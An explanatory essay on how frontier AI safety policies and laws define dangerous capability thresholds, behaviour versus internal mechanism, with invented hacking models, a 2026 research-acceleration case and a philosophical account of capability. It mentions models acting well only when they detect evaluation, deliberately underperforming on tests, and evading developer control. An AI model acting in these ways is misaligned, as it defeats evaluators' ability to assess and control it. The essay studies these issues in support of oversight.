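# Should Dangerous Capability Thresholds Depend on Mechanism or Only on Behaviour?

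## Capability thresholds and the two ways to define them

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a policy or law calls for stronger safeguards on an AI model. AI companies began publishing such thresholds in 2023, and legislators have since taken up the idea. A typical threshold describes something harmful that a model could do or help a person do, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, but not how the model would do it. One model might work out an attack step by step while another reproduces one memorized from its training data, and it isn't obvious that both have reached the same threshold.

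### Frontier models and dangerous capabilities

Thresholds apply to frontier models, loosely the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) added the condition that a frontier model also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities, and that researchers therefore understand it less well.

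Developers test these models because they don't choose a model's abilities one by one. They train a large network on a great deal of data, and some of the abilities that emerge surprise them. Shevlane and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when it wrote out intermediate steps. A developer can likewise end up with a model that is good at attacking software without having aimed for one. People could then misuse the ability, or the model could use it harmfully without a malicious user if training had failed to make it act as its developers intended. Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

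Some evaluations, or systematic tests of a model, measure capability, meaning what the model can do. Others measure propensity, meaning how likely it is to do something it can do. Shevlane and colleagues wanted both, but their rule of thumb for danger depends only on capability: a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves.

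### How an if-then rule works

A threshold rests on a rule that if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on such rules, works through one example. X is the ability to advise a malicious person, in conversation, well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can't do both should neither deploy nor store the model.

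Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who think they will never arrive can both support a rule like this, because the sceptics expect it to cost little more than running the tests.

Evaluators still have to find out whether the model can do X. In the ideal experiment, as the Carnegie Endowment describes it, two groups of capable amateurs would get the same money, time and equipment, but only one group could use the model. Evaluators would then compare how often each group succeeded in producing the weapon. The difference is the model's uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. For example, if 30 in 100 people succeeded with the model and 10 in 100 without it, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use stand-ins. They might set laboratory tasks with a harmless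 microbe or, far more cheaply, ask the model questions about biology.

A threshold also depends on the baseline used to measure added risk. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) compared a model with what people could do using search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from the baseline so that one dangerous model on the market couldn't be used to justify another.

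Timing is the other practical problem, because a model in training can pass a threshold between two tests. To address this, Anthropic planned in 2023 to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method). It also designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold buffer below the level that worried it.

### From proposal to policy

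Shevlane and colleagues argued in May 2023 that tests for dangerous capabilities should inform decisions about training, deployment and security. Company rules followed within months. The research organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, was advising on what it called responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous. Anthropic published the first one, effective September 19, 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials, and committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards.

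In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four grades of risk, from low to critical. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. In May 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's version. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the minimal ability a model would need to play a role in severe harm.

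The same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish documents of this kind, generally called frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, nine of which include capability thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes these policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

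The promises attached to the thresholds have since changed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less responsible ones. It also changed its threshold for automated AI research, which had been a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year. Both thresholds are defined by results, regardless of the internal mechanism that produces them.

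### Behaviour and mechanism

Behaviour means what a model outputs or does, given its inputs and tools. For thresholds, this has to include more than what the model ordinarily does for ordinary users. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted an ability if the company could bring it out with extra work costing less than 1% of the original training, and it ignored refusals because a thief could train those away. The policy described its target as the model's "underlying knowledge and abilities". This can be read as a claim about what the model would do if someone removed the refusals and tried hard to get the most out of it, which is still behaviour, though the phrase sounds like a claim about the model's internals.

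Mechanism means the internal computation that produces the behaviour. Interpretability researchers study it by examining a model's weights and the values the network computes as it processes an input. The steps that many models now write out before answering are a borderline case. They may indicate how the model reached its answer, but they are output, so they count as behaviour until someone shows that they match the internal computation.

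Most of the argument concerns two mechanisms, reasoning and pattern matching. Reasoning here means producing an answer by steps that track the structure of the problem, so it carries over to new cases. Pattern matching means producing an answer from stored examples or shallow cues that work only near the training data. A single model may well do both, even on the same problem.

### Two invented models

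In an invented example, two models, Deriver and Reciter, take a hacking test of 100 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the player has to get past a computer's defences and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each model solves 60. Deriver examines each target, finds the flaw and builds an attack that exploits it. Reciter recalls published attacks and applies the one that fits. The evaluators then write 100 new tasks around flaws that resemble nothing in either model's training data. Deriver solves 55 of them and Reciter solves 5.

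If the threshold is a score on the original test, such as 50% on the invented hacking test, both models have crossed it. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a threshold of this form for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, set at a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks.

A threshold that describes the danger in words can give a different result. OpenAI's 2023 framework set its medium level for cybersecurity at a model that greatly speeds up skilled operators, for instance by more than halving the time they need to turn a known flaw into an attack. Reciter might qualify, since it is good with known flaws. The high level includes finding and building valuable exploits against well-defended systems without human help, possibly by new techniques, and Deriver is much more likely to meet it. Neither definition mentions mechanism. The gap between 55 and 5 is itself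 a difference in behaviour, so someone who thinks that only behaviour should count can still treat the two models differently by using a threshold that covers unfamiliar targets as well as familiar ones.

Suppose a later version of Reciter has stored so many attacks, with such good cues for choosing among them, that it also solves 55 of the new tasks. It now ranks equal to Deriver under a behavioural definition, but it still falls short under a definition that requires reasoning, however many networks it can break into. A critic could object that a model with that record must be reasoning, or that the new tasks were less new than the evaluators believed, and either objection might be right. But supporters of a mechanism threshold must accept that two models could do equal damage on every target anyone has tried and only one would count as having crossed the threshold.

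Reciter's original 5% success rate also poses a risk. An attacker who used it against fourteen unfamiliar targets would have about an even chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent. Many real targets are familiar, because their owners haven't fixed well-known flaws.

### Three separate questions

Asking whether both models have "crossed the threshold" combines three questions: what defines the threshold, what evidence shows whether a model has crossed it, and which safeguards should follow. The early policy documents already treated these separately. METR listed limits, evaluation and protections as separate components of a good policy. Google DeepMind's framework first identifies dangerous levels of capability, then tests for them, then applies a plan to reduce the risk.

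The two questions should be kept separate because their answers can differ. Someone can define a threshold by behaviour alone and still use mechanism as evidence of how a model will behave in cases nobody has tested. For example, a threshold might be the ability to break into more than half of all unfamiliar networks of a certain kind. An evaluator who has only the first test result, 60 out of 100, doesn't yet know whether either model meets that threshold and can't test every network, so the evaluator has to extrapolate. If there is good reason to think a model succeeded by using stored attacks, the evaluator should forecast a low success rate on unfamiliar networks. If the model succeeded through steps that track how each target works, the forecast should be much higher.

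The Carnegie Endowment's primer combines the two answers in this way. Its threshold depends on a malicious person's chance of success with the model's help, regardless of the model's internal workings. In discussing tests, however, the primer cautions that a model which appears to have the dangerous capability may be relying on "brittle 'memorization'" of similar tasks it has seen. Shevlane and colleagues similarly define dangerous capabilities mostly by what a model can do, yet recommend that evaluation should eventually also examine how a model produced its behaviour. A further reason they give, unrelated to memorization, is that a model that can tell it is being evaluated might behave well only during the evaluation.

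Tests can also understate what a model can do. A model that fails might have passed with better prompts, more tools or some further training, and the effort to bring out its best performance is called elicitation. According to the Carnegie Endowment, most current tests are deliberately easier than the dangerous task, so a poor score is some evidence that the model is far from the threshold, while a good score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it. A developer may use a poor score in a safety case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In one kind, the inability argument, the developer argues that the model cannot cause the harm at all.

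The reverse combination is also possible. Someone could hold that only reasoning should count towards a threshold but rely entirely on behavioural evidence for it, by writing new tasks and checking whether the score drops sharply. That might be the practical course, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current interpretability and verification methods depend on assumptions and are rarely competitive in practice.

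In 2025, according to the same report, several developers strengthened their safeguards without first settling whether a new model was over a threshold, because they could not rule out that further testing would show it was. Two models on the same side of a threshold can also need different safeguards. Fixing published flaws would help defenders a good deal against Reciter but much less against Deriver, so Deriver's developer would have more reason to restrict who can use the model and to guard its weights.

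Expensive safeguards can bias the answers to the other two questions. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic said it rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because a company has an incentive not to declare that its model has crossed a threshold when crossing it triggers very expensive measures or a pause. Such a company would benefit from concluding that a high score came from memorised answers, although that conclusion might be true.

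## How company policies and laws define dangerous capability

Whether a company can explain away a high score as memorised answers depends on how it worded its threshold, and most current wording makes this difficult. Some thresholds describe a task the model can carry out, such as writing a working attack on an unreported flaw. Others describe an effect in the world, such as amateurs making a weapon they couldn't have made alone. A few phrases refer to an ability inside the model, but they mostly concern deception or appear in passages about evidence and safeguards.

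An evaluator can set a task and score the result. A model's effects are harder to test because they also depend on who uses it, what other resources those people have and how strong their targets' defences are. These factors can change, so the same model could have a given effect one year and not the next.

### Weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it.

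The higher threshold covers novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise now needed to develop them. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team could then take a new chemical or biological agent from design to release without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes, the specialists might number in the hundreds, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon would have to be capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

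The word "functionally" means that the model only has to do the specialist's job, by whatever means, even though a human specialist would also bring understanding to the team. A developer could therefore avoid the threshold by showing that its model fails at the job, but not by showing that it has no real grasp of virology. A model that only recalled published protocols would probably fail, since nobody has published the protocol for a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Requiring novelty thus rules out some of the same models that requiring reasoning would, and it can be applied without looking inside the network.

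OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates known from novel weapons in much the same way. It describes its thresholds as things a model might help someone do, or do on its own, that could meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats, and the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Both criteria concern the model's effect on what people can do. A model can also reach Critical by performing a task itself, namely completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat through connected laboratory equipment, without human intervention.

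OpenAI measures a novice's gain against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold similarly uses a 2023 baseline. Without a fixed date, such thresholds would become harder to reach as the technology improved, because a novice who already has a strong chatbot may gain little from a slightly stronger one, even if either would have made an enormous difference in 2021.

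### Known and new cyberattacks

OpenAI maintains a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's and the European Union's rules for frontier AI. It sorts models into three tiers for most kinds of risk. In cybersecurity and weapons, the upper two tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

A Tier 1 model offers about as much help with cyberattacks as public resources do, or gives material technical assistance to operations that use known methods. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks that keep small organisations from attacking at scale. It might automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A Tier 3 model with tools can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention,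 or devise and carry out a new attack strategy when given only a high-level goal.

Reciter, the invented model that recalls published attacks, would belong in Tier 1 if it only helped people apply them. It might well reach Tier 2 if it could run entire operations by itself, since many reasonably hardened targets still have known flaws. This isn't certain, because OpenAI's examples for that tier include technical novelty. Reciter wouldn't reach Tier 3, because it almost always fails on flaws unlike those in its training data. Deriver would have a better chance of reaching Tier 3, though its 55 successes on invented tasks wouldn't show how it would do against critical systems.

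OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives novelty more weight at the Critical level than at the High level because the two levels address different harms. At the High level, the danger is that automation would multiply existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. A model that works from memory can do that. At the Critical level, OpenAI worries about new methods, which are harder to defend against because they are unpredictable and scarce. OpenAI doesn't need a view about how the model arrives at its attacks to set either threshold.

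### Faster AI research

Evaluators cannot directly test Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In principle it covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and a likely strength of its models.

A model could meet the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It could also meet the threshold through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also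 be plausible that automation, rather than more staff, more computing power or higher general productivity, substantially explains the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. A year of doubled progress would therefore bring roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling every researcher's productivity might not achieve this, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic clarified the point in April 2026, after readers noted that the February wording could be read either way.

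Anthropic revised the threshold again in July to address a harder case. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research while a chip shortage halves it. Progress continues at its old rate, but it would be half as fast without the tools. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because if the two effects kept cancelling out, there could be a strong argument for expecting steady progress. The threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

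Two companies could therefore have identical models and only one would have crossed the threshold, because the other was short of chips. The threshold describes a whole research programme, including its staff and equipment, and a model's ability is just one cause of the result. The condition about automation does call for an inquiry into mechanism, but only into why a company's progress sped up, not into how the network computes its answers.

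OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement can also be met by an increase in the pace of progress, but the increase must be much larger. Under the Preparedness Framework's lagging indicator, a model would have to cause a generation-sized improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the company would have to sustain that speed for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. The leading indicator, which would be enough by itself, is an agent that does research better than any human scientist. A laboratory that doubled its pace could meet Anthropic's condition and still be far from meeting OpenAI's lagging indicator.

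### Phrases that reach inside the model

Anthropic lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one of them depends heavily on usage. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". A model in storage wouldn't meet this threshold, but it might if it were used throughout an AI company. "Goal-directed" is the closest Anthropic's thresholds come to describing an inner state. OpenAI's exploratory tiers for loss of control similarly mention situational awareness.

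In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind still sets each Critical Capability Level at the minimum needed for a particular path to harm. The assessment also explicitly includes reasoning and scientific understanding, but this is not a mechanism threshold, because the level itself still depends on the path to harm. An evaluator would also normally test scientific understanding by asking questions and marking the answers, which is behavioural evidence.

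Anthropic's research threshold does not depend on a model's mechanism, but the safeguards that follow include studying it. For models that reach the threshold, Anthropic plans systematic assessments of behaviour and propensities that meaningfully incorporate mechanistic interpretability.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human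 did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The comparison with human crimes is awkward for anyone who wants a purely behavioural law. Murder requires a guilty state of mind as well as a death, so a strict reader could ask what would count as a guilty state of mind in a model. The sensible reading is probably that the law covers conduct of that kind regardless of the model's state of mind, though a court might still have to decide.

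SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't say how capable a model must be before stronger safeguards are due. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, is more specific. Developers must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They may also include propensities or estimates of risk in the definitions. The Code tells developers to consider capabilities such as long-range planning and a model's ability to reason about itself. These are named as inner abilities, but the tiers must still be measurable, which in practice means observing what the model does.

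Both sets of rules let developers set the exact thresholds, so company wording has become part of how the law works. OpenAI's two documents show that a company's capability tiers can correspond only loosely to the legal definition of harm. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework uses the legal scale of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars. The financial threshold fell at least a hundredfold, yet the upper tiers for weapons and cyberattacks stayed almost the same. A model could conceivably help someone kill 60 people while remaining in Tier 1. OpenAI might reply that the tiers are only part of its assessment, which also considers the probability and scale of harm and the risk that remains after safeguards.

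### Rules for cases of doubt

Tests often fail to bring out everything a model can do, so a policy needs a rule for inconclusive results. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use, because better techniques and surrounding software may get more out of the same model. It also reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

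Some of OpenAI's tests can likewise help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but can't establish that it has. A model that fails an easy enough test is probably below the threshold, but it's unclear whether a model that passes has reached it, and OpenAI has sometimes treated such models as if they had. OpenAI describes this past practice as an example of a safety margin, but doesn't promise to do the same every time.

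Under this rule, a company can't treat a model as below a threshold merely because it suspects memorisation. Suppose Reciter's developer thinks that the model's 60 successes out of 100 came from remembered attacks. If the threshold covers unfamiliar targets, the developer would still have to rule out that Reciter could handle them, for instance by writing new tasks and trying hard to get it to succeed. Evidence about the model's internal computation could in principle help too. OpenAI bases its final determination on a holistic judgement of all the available evidence, and that wording doesn't exclude interpretability.

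The Preparedness Framework has a separate provision for a model that deliberately underperforms. OpenAI says it would either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored otherwise.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its predefined evaluations with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It explained that predefined tests might miss emerging risks or trigger too early. It also dropped the 1% rule for elicitation and the sixfold buffer, and decided instead to match the effort a likely adversary would make. It said the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough for confident predictions about how large a buffer to require.

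In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold then in force for AI research. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like", so it decided not to rely on those assessments alone. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

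Version 3.4 relies even more on argument. Anthropic says it can't yet be highly specific in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks developers to make a strong case for safety. It acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. A fixed test can become obsolete or miss the danger, but outsiders can at least see whether a model passed it.

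### A threshold met by forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold for AI research, a finding that depended on the words "or expect". The dispute over how close the company was to the threshold had begun months earlier. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed it. Anthropic's argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

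In its public risk report that August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true overall figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

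In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The outcome in August would have been different if Anthropic had treated the threshold as met whenever it couldn't rule out a doubling, as OpenAI has sometimes done with its own thresholds. Under that rule, Anthropic's private estimate would have been enough to meet the threshold. Because the central estimate was close to the threshold, the choice of rule mattered more than a more precise measurement probably would have.

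METR published its own measurement on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Their main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores into one measure of capability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

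When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, as the best models approach the maximum score, and they consist of well-specified tasks whose connection to wider abilities is uncertain. So assessing a threshold that describes a real-world effect still depended largely on test scores, which are hard to interpret.

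METR also had to judge what caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. If that guess is right and the contributions simply add up, AI accounted for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would have been about 1.18 times the old rate. The measured pace of 1.9 is only 1.6 times that rate. Anthropic's definition requires a doubling of the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, so even a measured 2.0 might not show that the definition had been met. However, AI may already have been helping during the earlier period, which would make the true baseline lower and the acceleration larger.

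Outsiders can't resolve this themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

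Anthropic reached its own determination within days, on different grounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of Anthropic's documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, the company said it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus for investors, it said the company itself had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

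That reading is reasonable, but it exposes a difficulty in the policy, which defines the danger by the pace of a research programme but applies one of its safeguards to individual models. Anthropic must obtain an outside review whenever a risk report has significant redactions and covers "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the research threshold. If the company has met the threshold but its newest released model hasn't, it isn't obvious that any model triggers the review. Acting on a forecast still gives a company more time to prepare than waiting until it has observed doubled progress.

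### Measures that name no dangerous task

Lawmakers use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models the rules cover before anyone has tested them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

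Compute measures how much computation went into training a model, but not what the model can do. Deriver and Reciter would count equally if their training had used the same number of operations, even though one solves eleven times as many of the new hacking tasks. But a developer can estimate compute before training begins, and the figure stays the same even if the model underperforms on a test.

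A fixed compute limit also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If efficiency tripled every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after that, both below a limit of 10^26. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before, and it keeps its Preparedness Framework independent of the compute limits in law. Compute is more useful as a rough way to decide whom to regulate than as a sign that a model has become dangerous.

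In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure based on output. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

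Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word or fragment that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ), or one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the probability is always one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower is better, and the lowest possible value is 1.

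Perplexity is a behavioural measure because it depends only on the model's output probabilities. It also doesn't require a list of every dangerous task in advance, which could help with abilities that nobody has thought to test. But a low value doesn't show what the model can do with its predictions, or whether it is reasoning or recalling, because a model that has memorised a passage will predict it almost perfectly. Evaluators would at least have to use new test text and keep it secret.

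Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. The last objection is serious for a safety limit because such practice can make a model much better at long tasks, including hacking, without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

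## What it means for a model to have a capability

Most thresholds in company policies depend on what a model can do or help a person do, but evaluators observe only what it did on particular questions under particular conditions. To infer what it can do from what it did, they need an account of what "can" means. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) built one from a long debate about human abilities.

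Before testing starts, an evaluator has to decide what counts as exercising the ability. To test two-digit addition, the evaluator might supply pairs such as 23 and 34 and count an answer as a success if it equals the sum. The evaluator also has to decide what belongs to the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its core network, meaning the architecture and the learned numbers. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the wording of the prompt, the method for picking words from the network's probabilities, and any tools. They regard this boundary as largely a matter of convention, and they accept that very complex software around a network can amount to a new model.

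### The simple view

On the simple view, a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most machine learning practitioners work with something like this view. Similar definitions are still in use. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour across groups of similar test items. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance to be significantly above a baseline and to remain so under small changes in wording.

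The simple view meets two of the three conditions that Harding and Sharadin set for any account of capabilities. It requires success to be reliable, and it allows for a model that has a capability but fails to show it. It doesn't meet the third condition, because it doesn't rule out success by coincidence.

### Luck, bad conditions and coincidence

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, that may have been luck. They make the same point about models with an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token (a word or part of a word) at random. UNIFORM could produce any answer that a language model could, but nobody would say that it can answer questions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer would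 be about 1 in 10^47.

How reliably a model must succeed to count as having an ability depends on the ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a minimum success rate to separate stable capability from lucky guesses, but Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, even one situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern. The time and effort lost in a failed attempt matter too. A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can try many computer networks with little effort, but it would be much less useful to someone who needed months in a laboratory for each attempt.

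Kevin could also have the ability and still fail, for instance because the room was dark. Cognitive scientists call the ability competence and its expression on a given occasion performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines a model's competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, without assuming that the model has knowledge.

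Some failures come from extra demands in the test. A model may do worse when asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English than when a researcher compares the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Other failures come from the way a model receives text. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a model may process "strawberry" as three chunks rather than ten letters, so miscounting its letters is closer to a failure of perception than of thought. A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that chose the wrong word for a blank in a sentence after a few rounds of internal processing, but preferred the right one after more.

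They complain that researchers apply the distinction mostly in one direction, doubting a model's successes but accepting its failures at face value. This habit would be dangerous in safety testing, because a developer that wrongly accepted a failure might release a model without the safeguards it needed.

The simple view doesn't rule out success by coincidence. Suppose Kevin gets every vase right because he has seen them all before and memorised which are forgeries. His perfect score is evidence that he can recognise those vases, but not that he can detect forgeries. Or he might be picking out the worn vases, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. A model can also succeed by repeating test answers from its training data. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions. An evaluator could also write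 prompts that contain the answers, and on the simple view a model that reliably copied them out would have the ability being tested.

Memorisation doesn't always rule out a capability, however. In a footnote, Harding and Sharadin allow that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, or had a shortcut that gave the right answer for every vase, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries. Millière and Rathkopf, by contrast, say a model with a giant table of stored sums wouldn't be competent at addition, because it couldn't apply them to new cases.

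These positions are compatible as long as the claim states which inputs it covers. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a table with 8,100 entries covers every case. For pairs of ten-digit numbers, the table would need about 8 × 10^19 entries, and a model that reliably added those would almost certainly be using a more general method. Millière and Rathkopf count a general algorithm for addition as competence even if no person adds that way, which is a reason not to make a threshold depend on human-like reasoning.

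### Adding a condition about trying

Harding and Sharadin exclude coincidental success by adapting an old idea about human ability, that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X whenever it was "trying" to do X, under some set of background conditions. A model is "trying" in their sense if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X. They take no position on whether models have intentions.

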